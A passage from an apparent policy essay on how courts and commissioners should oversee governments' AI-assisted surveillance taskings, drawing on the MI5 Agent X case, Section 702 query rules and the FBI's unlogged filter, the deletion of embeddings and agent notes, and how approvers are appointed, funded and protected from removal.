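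The falsehood came to light only because De Simone later found his notes and recordings of the conversations. MI5 apologized and commissioned two investigations, which blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. In July 2025 the Divisional Court said it could not rely on their conclusions.

Deputy Commissioner Sir John Goldring reported on a third investigation in July 2026. He concluded that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies", according to Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026). According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), others at MI5 knew the officer had confirmed X's role to the journalist, and X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions.

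The Home Secretary promised tighter oversight of MI5, but on 3 November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest. The police can still refer any evidence of a crime to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

### Why the approvers did not notice

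In each case, the agency's own records contradicted what it was telling outsiders. The FBI had the information about Page's work for the other agency, MI5's board had papers on its data problem, and X's file contained evidence of the truth. Someone who had only the application could not have discovered this, however carefully they read it. An inspector general with access to the files exposed the errors about Page, MI5 reported its data problem late, and in X's case a journalist happened to have kept his recordings.

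These cases are a biased sample. When an agency corrects a draft because a judge questioned it, nobody writes a report, so the public hears mostly about the falsehoods that got through. The audit of 29 applications is better evidence about ordinary cases, and it suggests that small errors are common and material ones much rarer. But it mainly tested whether statements had support, so it could easily have missed serious omissions.

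The Agent X case also shows a limit of the permanent advocate who would oppose the government in AI cases. The special advocates asked the right question, and the agency gave them a false answer. An advocate therefore needs to be able to search the agency's files, at least in a random selection of cases and in every case that involves a political movement. This would spread secrets more widely, as agencies will object, but a few security-cleared staff working on the agency's premises would add little to the number of people who already know them.

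Some claims in an application for an AI tasking are easier to check than the reliability of an informant. If the ministry says its system wrongly flags one innocent person in 100, the judge's staff can rerun the system on the same test cases, then on cases the ministry did not choose.

### When an AI system writes the application

So far, people have written the misleading texts. An agency could also have an AI system read the case files and draft the application, and because applications are secret, it would be hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens. IPCO (2025) wants to understand how AI may increase the number of people agencies can investigate and change how far they intrude on privacy. Automatic drafting could increase the number of people, because the work of preparing applications is one limit on how many an agency makes.

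The most familiar danger is that the AI system invents a fact. Lawyers have already filed court papers citing cases that an AI system made up. In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist. In a one-sided procedure, if the system invents a meeting between two suspects, no opposing party is there to dispute it.

Software can catch many fabricated claims by linking every factual statement to a document and rejecting any statement that the document does not support. This would automate much of the work of a Woods File. But it would have accepted the FBI lawyer's altered email, since the altered text supported the false statement, so the software should compare important documents with the original sender's copy. It also cannot tell whether a genuine document is true, so an application could quote Steele's reports perfectly and still mislead the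 judge about Page.

An AI system can mislead without inventing anything. If an official asks for the strongest possible case against a suspect, the system may pick the 20 most damaging facts from 10,000 pages and leave out the rest. Every sentence in its draft would pass a source check. People do this too, but a human investigator who has read the whole file knows what is missing, while an official who has read only the AI system's draft may not.

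AI could help most with this problem. The judge's staff could give a second AI system the same files and tell it to argue for the target, which is close to what the duty of candour already requires of the applicant. Horowitz recommended that the FBI's request form require agents to identify any information that contradicts their case. A good search of the FBI's files might have found the doubts about Steele's reports before the renewals, though even a thorough search will miss a conversation that nobody wrote down. The judge's office should run this search itself, because a ministry could give its own system weak instructions or keep awkward files from it.

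A subtler risk is that polished writing can hide weak evidence. A judge who has read hundreds of applications may learn that a vague paragraph from a human investigator can mean the evidence is thin, but an AI system can write equally smooth paragraphs about strong and weak evidence. To reduce this risk, a judge could ask for a plain list of the central facts, with the source and the main reason for doubt beside each one, and read it before the argument.

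Complete logs would help with all these dangers. The agency could record each instruction to the drafting system, each file the system opened and each version of the text. If an official had written "leave out the trial results", an inspector could find the instruction years later without depending on a journalist's old recordings. But the agency must not be able to edit the logs. Officials who know about them may also give their worst instructions orally.

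### Who swears to the text?

An oath is supposed to give the signer a personal reason to get the facts right. It already works badly when the signer has little first-hand knowledge. MI5 gave some of its evidence about Agent X in "corporate" witness statements, in which one officer speaks for the organization using information from colleagues. IPCO reports that lawyers did not explain the duty of candour to those colleagues, assuming they already understood it. A text an AI system assembled from thousands of files makes this problem worse, because there may be nobody who knows where all of it came from.

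An AI system cannot go to prison or lose its career for a false statement, so its signature would add nothing. The Divisional Court's guidance for agencies like MI5 is a better starting point. Under it, the person with the most direct knowledge should give the evidence. If someone else does, they must name the people it came from and explain exactly how they checked it.

An AI-drafted application should include sworn statements from two people. The investigator in charge should swear that the central facts are true, that they have read the source for each one, and that they know of nothing important that is missing. A technical official should swear to the instructions the drafting system received, the files it could and could not search, and any errors that staff found in its drafts. Neither should be able to blame the software for an error they could have found by checking.

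The oath would slow applications down, and it should, because investigators need time to check what they are swearing to. An investigator who had the system write 300 applications overnight could not honestly swear to them in the morning, and the oath would become a formality. Auditors of the FBI's Woods Files found that supervisors had certified the files but generally left no evidence of how thoroughly they had reviewed them.

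The law should also specify in advance who is responsible for a false application. Green reports in *Spies and judges* (2026) that the High Court did not pursue contempt partly because MI5 appears to have no legal identity of its own, which made it unclear whom to hold responsible. Green argues that the head of MI5 could stand in for it, as chief constables do for their police forces. A statute on AI taskings could name the head of the agency as the person responsible.

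Heavy penalties can also encourage silence. MI5's board was warned that the Commissioner might stop approving its warrants, and MI5 then waited about four months before telling him. British agencies must report certain errors within ten working days, but the period starts only once their internal processes have established an error, so a long investigation can come first. For AI taskings, the period should start when anyone on the staff reports a serious doubt. An agency that tells the judge within that time could keep its approval while it fixes the problem, and one that stays silent should lose the approval and have to delete the results.

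## Limits on what may be done with the results

Suppose the ministry tells the judge the truth and wins approval for its narrower search. It now has a list of about 190 people whose phones were near at least two burning cars, and perhaps 50 of them are innocent. The tax authority, the border police and the governing party's campaign staff might all find that list useful. Approval to analyze the records should not cover those later uses, so the law also needs rules on how officials keep, search and share the results.

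Section 702's minimization and querying rules limit what staff can do with Americans' messages to foreign targets once the agencies have collected them.

### Keeping, sharing and searching

Agencies should delete most information about Americans after five years, though a senior official can extend that period by stating in writing that the information serves an authorized intelligence need. When an agency shares a report, it usually replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records its decision, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

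A query is a search of the raw messages using a term such as a name or email address. To run one, staff must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting they will find some, and choose terms that bring up little else.

The FBI has stricter rules because it also investigates ordinary crime and has a poor record. Its staff once searched for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In April 2024 Congress tightened the rules and wrote several existing FBI policies into law. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes how they work. (PCLOB, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, is a US watchdog agency. Its staff wrote the report, and the board did not vote on it.) If an agent wants to search for an American scientist whom a foreign spy may be trying to recruit:

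1. The agent must choose to include Section 702 data. Until 2021 the FBI's system included it unless the agent opted out.
2. The agent writes down the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence.
3. A supervisor or FBI lawyer approves the search before it runs. Searches about politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval, and those about religious figures need a lawyer's.
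4. An FBI auditor checks the search afterwards, and the Justice Department must do so within 180 days.

The FBI receives raw messages from only about 3% of Section 702 targets. It may not search them purely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as finding material that prosecutors must give to a defendant. An FBI agent can search without prior approval if someone's life is in danger.

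No judge approves these searches. Starting in 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. Agents were able to open the results without an order, so the rule depended on their noticing that it applied.

### What the search counts leave out

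The FBI used 119,383 search terms about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department found that 98.66% of the searches it audited in the year after the 2024 law complied with the rules.

Some of the decline in searches may be undesirable. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that long forms, frequent audits and fear of discipline may discourage agents from running justified searches. They had also heard of agents reading through the messages by hand instead, which is slower and could expose more people's conversations.

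The counts are also incomplete. They record distinct search terms, so a name that agents searched 50 times counts once. The audits cover only searches that the FBI itself identifies as about Americans. A bigger gap came from a filter in one of the FBI's main systems for FISA data. Since 2014, staff who had run a search could pick a participant from a menu and see only that person's messages.

An agent could search for a foreign diplomat without a supervisor's approval. The menu might list an American professor who had written to the diplomat. The agent could then select her and read their whole correspondence without giving a reason, asking anyone or leaving a record.

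Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new query, and the FBI switched the filter off. Later that year the FBI restored it with logging and the usual prompts for approval.

The FISC described the problem in an opinion of 18 March 2025. The court also said the FBI "seems to be improving" and cited reviews of 17 field divisions in which 99.1% of searches met the standard for a query. That rate is encouraging for the searches the FBI recorded, but it cannot include those that left no record.

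PCLOB's staff think the filter probably did little harm to privacy, since it almost always showed messages that the agent's first search had already found. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) objects that nobody knows how many searches the FBI really ran in 2024 or whether it abused the tool. PCLOB is probably right that the filter revealed few extra messages. But an agent with 10,000 messages about a diplomat might never have noticed the professor. The filter made it easy to study her in particular, and the rules on searching for Americans are meant to control that kind of search.

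The filter does not by itself explain the drop in the counts, because the earlier totals also excluded its use. It could explain part of the drop if agents used it more as the rules on ordinary searches tightened. Nobody can check whether they did, because the FBI cannot reconstruct how often they used it.

The still-secret FISC opinion of 17 March 2026 appears to concern the same kind of tool. According to the Brennan Center, which relies on reports in the New York Times and Washington Post, the FBI had been using another filter without following the 2024 rules, and the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If so, the 2025 counts are also incomplete.

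Wyden (2026) told other senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and set out the details in a classified letter. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to publish the opinion by 15 May, but the government did not. "Abuses" could mean missing paperwork or searches for the president's critics.

The second possibility is harder to dismiss because the FBI's searches about political, media and religious figures and groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that the likely causes were operational need and staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but it had not formally studied the increase.

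### Should a judge approve each search?

The ordinary courts have faced this question in one criminal case. In 2011 federal agents arrested Hasbajrami, a US permanent resident, as he tried to fly to Pakistan via Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance, and the court let him withdraw the plea. He later pleaded guilty again but kept his right to challenge the surveillance on appeal.

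In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could collect a defendant's messages to foreign targets without a warrant. But it treated a later search of the stored messages as a separate event that must also be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The court compared this to the rule that police who lawfully take a suspect's phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it.

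The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the trial court went further in February 2025, holding that searching for an American in Section 702 data generally requires a warrant. The government argued for a foreign intelligence exception, but its searches had taken place over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated its aims. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed the rules in force in 2011. Hasbajrami has appealed again.

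The FISC had ruled the opposite in 2024, finding that the targeting, minimization and querying rules together make searches reasonable without a warrant. If the appeals court sides with the trial judge, agents could keep running searches that the FISC allows, but a court in New York could then exclude the evidence. That would deter few searches, since prosecutors rarely use FISA evidence.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, defends the FISC's view on the grounds that a phone can contain a person's whole life, while Section 702 data mostly shows an American's contacts with foreign intelligence targets. This distinction is reasonable, but the ministry's merged records in the example request reveal far more of a person's life than Section 702 data does. Even someone who accepts the FISC's reasoning could want a judge to approve searches of those records.

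Supporters of a warrant requirement say the government should need a warrant to read an American's messages, even if it was watching the person at the other end. Wyden says that in all his time on the intelligence committee, he has never heard a convincing national security argument against the requirement.

Opponents of a warrant requirement reply that a search collects nothing new, and that agents often run one because they do not know whether someone is a threat. Matt Olsen, a former senior Justice Department official, testified in 2023 that getting a court order can take weeks. Many Americans in the data are also potential victims. In early 2021 one FBI user ran several large batches of searches for possible victims of Russian hacking, and these made up nearly all of the FBI's roughly 3.2 million searches about Americans in that half-year. Some warrant bills would require the FBI to show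 that each victim was a foreign agent, which it could hardly do. The Government Surveillance Reform Act includes exceptions meant to address this problem, covering emergencies, consent and some defensive cybersecurity searches.

*A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries* (Joel, 2026) describes a compromise bill from Jim Himes that would require the FBI to get a FISC order before reading the results of a search about an American. The FBI would only have to show that the results were reasonably likely to include foreign intelligence. At 2025 levels, the court could receive up to about 140 requests a week.

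Joel, a former civil liberties official at ODNI, proposes that the court approve only sensitive searches in advance and review the others afterwards. He would add searches for people taking part in protests to the sensitive category, and ban searches based solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. If the court found persistent violations, it could temporarily require prior approval for more kinds of search. As a precedent, the FISC once approved searches of the NSA's bulk phone records in advance, using a standard lower than probable cause.

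The 839 sensitive searches of 2025 would have meant about 16 requests a week. The yearly total is more than three times the number of surveillance and search applications the court received in 2025, but each request would be far shorter. Adding protesters would increase the total by an unknown amount. Joel's plan is the best of these options for AI taskings because it uses the judge's time on the searches most likely to serve a political purpose. Its weakness is that the agency decides which searches to label sensitive, and a tool like the FBI's filter would bypass the judge.

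### When a model reads the whole database

AI makes it harder to say what counts as a search. In 2023 the FISC approved NSA rules that do not count "processing" as a query. Processing includes a machine identifying, labelling or organizing messages, unless the machine shows information to a person or uses it for investigation, analysis or prevention. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive but returns information only when an analyst runs a query. The tools are secret, but according to the Texas Law Review note, they probably resemble a search engine built on a large language model.

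Under the NSA's rules, a model that read every message to build an index would probably count as exempt processing. If an official then asked it to summarize the messages, the exemption would no longer apply, because the model would be showing information to a person. The exemption would also end if the model scanned the database every night and sent names straight to a border control system, because the government would have used the information even though no person had read it.

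The stricter rules for Americans could still fail to apply, because they depend on a search term that is likely to identify a specific American. The question "Who is organizing the protests?" does not identify anyone. Just Security points out that a model could answer it by naming someone whose own messages never use the word "protest". An official could thus get 20 Americans' names from a question that does not count as a search about any American.

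Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026) proposes counting each time a language model takes in an American's communications as a query. The campaign group's rule would close the gap, but building one index could then count as millions of queries. Nobody could review a warrant application for each, and the total would not show whom officials had investigated.

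It would be better to count any output of information about an identifiable person, whether to an official or to another system, as a search about that person, whatever the official typed. The system could hold back the names until the official had given a reason and obtained any approval needed. A description such as "the only paediatrician in the village" would count, because anyone could work out who it was, but a summary that said only "about 300 people planned the marches" would not. Counting outputs matters because models can also work out the names behind labels like "USP1" without anyone making a formal request.

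People depend on the judge's approval of the tasking to protect them from having a machine read their records, because counting outputs does not prevent that reading.

### Embeddings, agent memory and model weights

Deleting the original records may not delete what an AI system has learned from them. How hard that information is to remove depends on where the system stores it.

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. They can contain enough information to reconstruct much of the original text, even though they may look anonymous. Linking each embedding to its source record lets the ministry delete both together.

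An AI agent may also save notes between tasks. While looking for organizers, it might write that a certain man meets the same six people every Tuesday. A year later, it could use that note in a tax investigation without reopening the location records. Notes are usually plain text and easy to delete, but only if the system recorded which data they came from.

Information is hardest to delete from model weights, the numbers a model adjusts during training. If the ministry trains a model on the records, information about one person may be spread across millions of weights, with no separate entry to erase. The reliable remedy is to discard the model and return to a version that was not trained on the records. The ministry should therefore get separate approval before training models on them.

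AI could also weaken time limits on keeping records, even if officials comply with them. Just Security warns that a model could write reasons for keeping vast numbers of messages, which an official would then simply sign. An official who signs 5,000 extensions in a day cannot have considered each one carefully, so the ministry should have to ask the judge for any extension and justify it for each group of records.

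### Reuse rules for the example request

A judge who approved the narrower search could attach these conditions:

1. The ministry may use the results only to identify and prosecute people who organized or committed violence at the protests listed in the approval. Any other use needs a new approval.
2. Any output about an identifiable person counts as a search about that person. The official must give a reason first, and the system must log it. The judge must approve the search in advance if it concerns a politician, a journalist, a religious leader or anyone's peaceful political activity.
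3. Every list, summary, embedding and agent note must carry the limits and expiry date of the original approval. Nobody may train a model on the records or results without separate approval.
4. Other agencies may receive results only for the approved purpose, and the same conditions apply to them.
5. The ministry must delete its working copies of records about people the system did not flag within 30 days, and files on innocent people once investigators clear them. It must keep anything a defendant might need.
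6. Inspectors must look for ways to see a person's information without creating a log entry, as FBI staff could with the filter.

Suppose six weeks later a large peaceful march is planned for Saturday, and an official asks the system, "Which people on the list will probably be there?" The first condition requires a new approval for this question, because the existing one covers crimes at past protests. This is true even if the official argues that the question serves the original purpose because the ministry wants to prevent more violence.

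Although the question names nobody, its answer would, so the question counts as a search about each person the system picks out. It also concerns attendance at a peaceful march, so the judge must approve it beforehand. The agent may already have a note that 12 people on the list usually travel together, but the third condition bars the agent from using that note to answer.

The judge should probably refuse a search of the whole list. About 50 of the 190 people are innocent, and the others may still attend a peaceful march. If the police had evidence that three people on the list had bought petrol and discussed burning a bus on Saturday, the judge could quickly approve a search for those three.

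The conditions would not stop an official from remembering a few names and passing them to a friend in the police. But they would make this harder to hide if officers had to record why they stopped someone at the march, because an inspector could compare the names of the people stopped with the ministry's list.

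## How approvers are appointed, paid and removed

A judge who refuses to let a ministry search for people planning to join a protest will annoy powerful people. How easily the judge can refuse depends on who appointed them, whether they want another term, who could dismiss them and who pays their staff. An approver can be well protected from pressure on one of these points but not another.

FISA and the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* differ on almost all of them:

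| | Judicial Commissioners (UK) | FISC judges (US) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | The Prime Minister, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor (the justice minister), the chief judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and usually the Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The Chief Justice alone |
| From what pool | Serving and former senior judges | Serving federal trial judges |
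| For how long | Three years, renewable | Up to seven years, not renewable |
| Who can remove | Both Houses of Parliament together. The Prime Minister can act alone only after events such as a bankruptcy or a prison sentence | Congress can remove a judge from the bench by impeachment. The president cannot |
| Who pays | The Treasury sets the judges' pay, and the Home Secretary provides staff and offices | The judiciary, from a budget that Congress votes |
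| Who supplies expertise | IPCO's staff and a Technology Advisory Panel | Staff lawyers and outside advisers whom the judges appoint |

### Who chooses the judges

Critics of the American court, the FISC, object that one person picks all its judges. John Roberts has been Chief Justice since 2005, so he has chosen every judge now on the court. He does not have to consult anyone or give reasons.

The usual reply is that every candidate is already a judge with life tenure, nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate. The Chief Justice is also outside the executive branch and gains little by pleasing an intelligence agency. This answers the fear of presidential pressure well. But if a chief justice trusts the agencies more than most judges do, that outlook could shape the court for decades.

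In Britain, several people, including senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, must jointly recommend a candidate, so any one of them can block an appointment. Because the Lord Chancellor is a member of the government, ministers can block a candidate, but they cannot appoint one whom the senior judges reject.

For AI taskings, no minister should have that veto. Senior judges could list willing and qualified colleagues and fill each vacancy by drawing a name at random. The lottery would sometimes pass over the best candidate, but nobody could use it to pick a compliant one.

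### Renewal and promotion

Around fifteen Commissioners serve three-year terms, so about five come up for renewal in an average year. A Commissioner who wants to stay has a reason not to upset the Prime Minister or the Lord Chancellor, and the Act does not require either of them to explain why they let an appointment lapse.

Defenders of renewal can point out that many Commissioners are retired judges with little left to gain. Renewal also keeps people who have learned the work. The first Commissioners started in August and September 2017. In 2020 some were reappointed, and the office planned a competition to find two new ones, according to IPCO's *Judicial Commissioners reappointed*.

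Sir Adrian Fulford warned MI5 in 2019 that his judges would probably refuse its warrants, even though his own appointment was renewable. This is the best evidence against the criticism that renewable terms discourage judges from refusing warrants, but it is only one case, and it involved a serious breach that MI5 had already admitted. The prospect of reappointment is more likely to affect close calls, where a judge can approve a doubtful warrant without feeling that they have done anything wrong.

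A single long term lets approvers gain experience without tempting them to please the government in the hope of reappointment. James Boasberg, for example, could not have stayed on the FISC for an eighth year, however he ruled. Serving trial judges may still hope for promotion to an appeals court, and the president makes those nominations. Retired judges appointed for a single term would have neither reason to please the government.

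Since 2024 Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has also been able to appoint temporary Commissioners if he and a Secretary of State agree that exceptional circumstances have caused a shortage. These judges do not need the joint recommendation. Each term lasts at most six months, and nobody can serve more than three years in total. The power would be useful in a pandemic, but temporary Commissioners have less security because they need a new term every six months rather than every three years.

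### The removals from the US privacy board

In the United States, the president might fire an approver who sits inside the executive branch. In 2025, the president fired members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes such as Section 702.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and were notified of their dismissal, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump removed all three of the board's Democrats. The board needs three members for a quorum (EPIC, 2025), and the loss of that quorum probably explains why it did not vote on its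 staff's 2026 report.

LeBlanc and Felten sued over their firing from the intelligence and privacy oversight board. LeBlanc's six-year term was due to run until January 2028. The law did not expressly stop the president from firing members, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had implied a limit by designing a nonpartisan body of experts. Without that limit, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

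Walton ordered the government to reinstate the fired board members, but on 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Justice Department argued that Congress rewrote much of the board's statute in 2007 and would have added protection from removal if it had wanted to. In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about a different agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

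### *Trump v. Slaughter*

That dispute concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its statute, unlike the privacy board's, let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can fire them at will. Otherwise, the majority argued, voters would not know whom to blame. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies.

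Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal, that the early evidence is mixed, and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, and she asked why the majority treated the bank differently.

The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also accepted that some bodies may have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing. The privacy board can reasonably claim to be such a body, since it can only review and advise.

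An executive body whose consent was legally required for AI taskings would find it harder to defend its members' protection from removal. It could argue that it only restrains the government, whereas the majority described executive power as enforcing laws against private people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But the majority also relied on Alexander Hamilton's warning against making the president subject to "the control and co-operation of others". A protected official who can veto a cabinet secretary's instruction seems very close to what Hamilton warned against. The privacy board might therefore keep its members even if a body with the power to refuse taskings could not.

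Staffing the body with judges would not solve this. The majority discussed two boards from the 1790s on which the Chief Justice sat, and thought the president could have removed him from the boards, though not from the bench. Judges on an American copy of IPCO inside the executive branch would be exposed to removal from it in the same way.

Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, are testing in court whether the title of judge protects them from being fired. An administrative board ruled that the president could fire two of them at will. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to review their case, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*.

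The president has prevailed in other cases. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that in October the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board. The case of the privacy board's fired members was still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with them.

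The FISC does not have this problem because its members are ordinary federal judges sitting as a court. An American approver for AI taskings should be a court too, if the Constitution allows judges to approve them.

If Congress put the approver in the executive branch, it could still make firing members less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. A quorum rule hurt the privacy board because without one it cannot issue reports, and the agencies it oversees carry on as before. But if the ministry needs the approver's consent to run a search, a president who empties the approver's seats also stops the search. The Senate would have to confirm any loyalists the president then nominated, provided the law allowed no acting members.

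### Who holds the budget

Britain's Judicial Commissioners are hard to fire, but their office depends for its resources on the Home Office, whose warrants they review. The Home Secretary signs MI5's warrants and also decides what staff, offices and equipment the Commissioners need. For 2025/26, the Home Secretary allocated the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) £15.31 million, about 4% (roughly £600,000) less than the year before.

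Since 2017, the office has taken on at least eight new duties without extra money, including oversight of how GCHQ decides whether to disclose software flaws it has found. To save money, it has cut the number of Commissioners and the days they work, and it carries out more inspections remotely. If 13 Commissioners had to handle the warrants that 15 handled in 2024, each would have about 500 a year instead of about 440, and fewer days to read them.

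There is no sign that the Home Office cut the budget as a punishment, and the Commissioner himself mentions the wider pressure on public spending. Although he depends on the department for funding, he uses the same annual report to criticize the outdated computer systems that hold intercepted material and to urge the Home Office to make replacing them a priority. The Act also requires the Home Secretary to consult him about resources. However, the Prime Minister can remove passages from the published report on grounds such as national security.

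A budget cut can weaken oversight even if nobody intends it to. The Home Office needs warrants approved, so it has a reason to pay for enough judges to approve them promptly. It has much less reason to pay for inspections, which mostly bring it bad news. IPCO said further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions on communications data. Inspections matter because inspectors can check an agency's own records, which a judge reading an application rarely does.

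The legislature should therefore set an AI approver's budget directly, with a separate sum for inspections. Britain does something similar for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. A commission made up mainly of MPs reviews its budget. Part of the approver's money could rise automatically with the number of taskings, so that a ministry could not overload the judges by sending twice as many.

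### The technical staff

Judges also depend on whoever explains the technology to them. If the only people who understand the ministry's AI system work for the ministry or its supplier, even a judge with perfect job security will have to take their word for how it works.

The nearest British precedent is the Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changing technology affects surveillance and privacy. It wrote IPCO's list of questions about AI models. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner appoints the panel's members and cannot delegate the choice to staff, so the agencies under oversight do not appoint the experts.

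But the panel only advises, and an AI approver would need people to take each system apart. In 2024 IPCO was still defining which uses of AI fell within its remit, and it gave inspectors a framework for recognizing them. A body that approved AI taskings every week would need at least these full-time staff:

- evaluators, to rerun the ministry's tests on cases the ministry did not choose
- data engineers, to trace where records came from and check that the ministry has deleted every copy, including embeddings and agent notes
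- security specialists, to look for ways of using the system without leaving a log
- statisticians, to explain to the judge how many innocent people a given error rate would affect

The technical staff would not be very expensive. If the body receives 200 taskings a year and each needs eight days of technical work, that is 1,600 days, or about a year's work for eight people. Doubling the number to cover inspections gives 16 people. At £150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £2.4 million a year, or about 16% of IPCO's budget. Computing power to run large models would add to the cost.

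Finding these people would be harder than paying for them, because most of the best candidates work for AI companies or intelligence agencies and many will want to go back. An engineer on loan from the ministry may know its system better than anyone, but has a career there to protect. The body should hire its own staff, keep them away from systems they helped build, and bar them for perhaps two years from joining a supplier whose system they assessed. The bar will deter some good candidates, so the pay may need to be higher.

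The staff also need access to agencies' documents and systems. British Commissioners have a legal right to both, but in 2023 the then Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. If the government withholds documents from a judge who approves AI taskings, the judge should be able to refuse every related request until it provides them.

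### A specification

An approver for AI taskings could work as follows:

1. **Appointment.** Senior judges list qualified colleagues, preferably retired ones, and fill vacancies by lot. No minister has a veto.
2. **Term.** Nine judges each serve a single term of nine years, and one leaves each year. A government in power for four years would then see four new judges, one short of a majority. With seven judges on seven-year terms, it would see a majority replaced.
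3. **Removal.** Only serious misconduct or incapacity is a ground for removal, and other judges decide whether it exists. In the United States the body has to be a court, and its judges can lose office only by impeachment.
4. **Money.** The legislature votes the budget for several years at a time, and none of it passes through a department that applies for approvals.
5. **Staff.** The judges appoint their own technical staff, who have their own computers and direct access to the system under review.
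6. **Vacancies.** If too few judges are in office, the government cannot start new taskings that need approval.

These rules would not ensure that judges decide correctly. The four FISC judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page had better job security than almost any other official, but that did not help them notice what the FBI had left out of its applications.

The main remaining weakness is the legislature. The Home Secretary can already change many of the Judicial Commissioners' functions by regulation, but only a new Act could take away their power to approve warrants. A leader whose party controls the legislature could pass such an Act, or leave the judges in office without funding. Requiring a two-thirds majority for changes would help only where the constitution lets one legislature bind the next, which Britain's does not.

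## Prior approval, later audit and the speed of AI

Nine judges can read only a limited number of requests in a day, while a single AI system can open thousands of files in an hour, so some of the checking has to happen afterwards. Under prior authorization, an official cannot act until an approver agrees. In an after-the-fact audit, inspectors examine what officials and their systems have already done, and can demand corrections or recommend punishment.

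### What each can catch

Only prior approval can prevent harm that nobody can repair later, such as a wrongful arrest. But a judge who approves something in advance has to rely on a forecast. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can get data straight from American companies, which might return anything from a list of contacts to several years of messages. IPCO told MI5 that it was giving this variation too little thought, and now requires agencies to tell the judge what period of stored data they want. An auditor can count the messages that actually arrived.

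An agency cannot always foresee its own mistakes. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, describes a method that GCHQ used to discover new suspects. Unknown to GCHQ, one internet application worked in an unusual way that made the method unreliable. The method linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism. On five occasions, officers at ports or airports detained people, copied their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, so a judge would not have learned of it from a request for approval, even if GCHQ had disclosed everything it knew.

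Auditors can also see patterns across many cases, including conduct that nobody submitted for approval. In 2023 IPCO's inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements with companies that might hand over communications data voluntarily. A paragraph in the code of practice told agencies not to invite phone and internet companies to disclose data this way by relying on exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that their arrangements did not need an exemption. IPCO disagreed and recorded an error, but accepted that following the paragraph strictly was unworkable. The government has since removed the paragraph, so the audit resulted in a looser rule.

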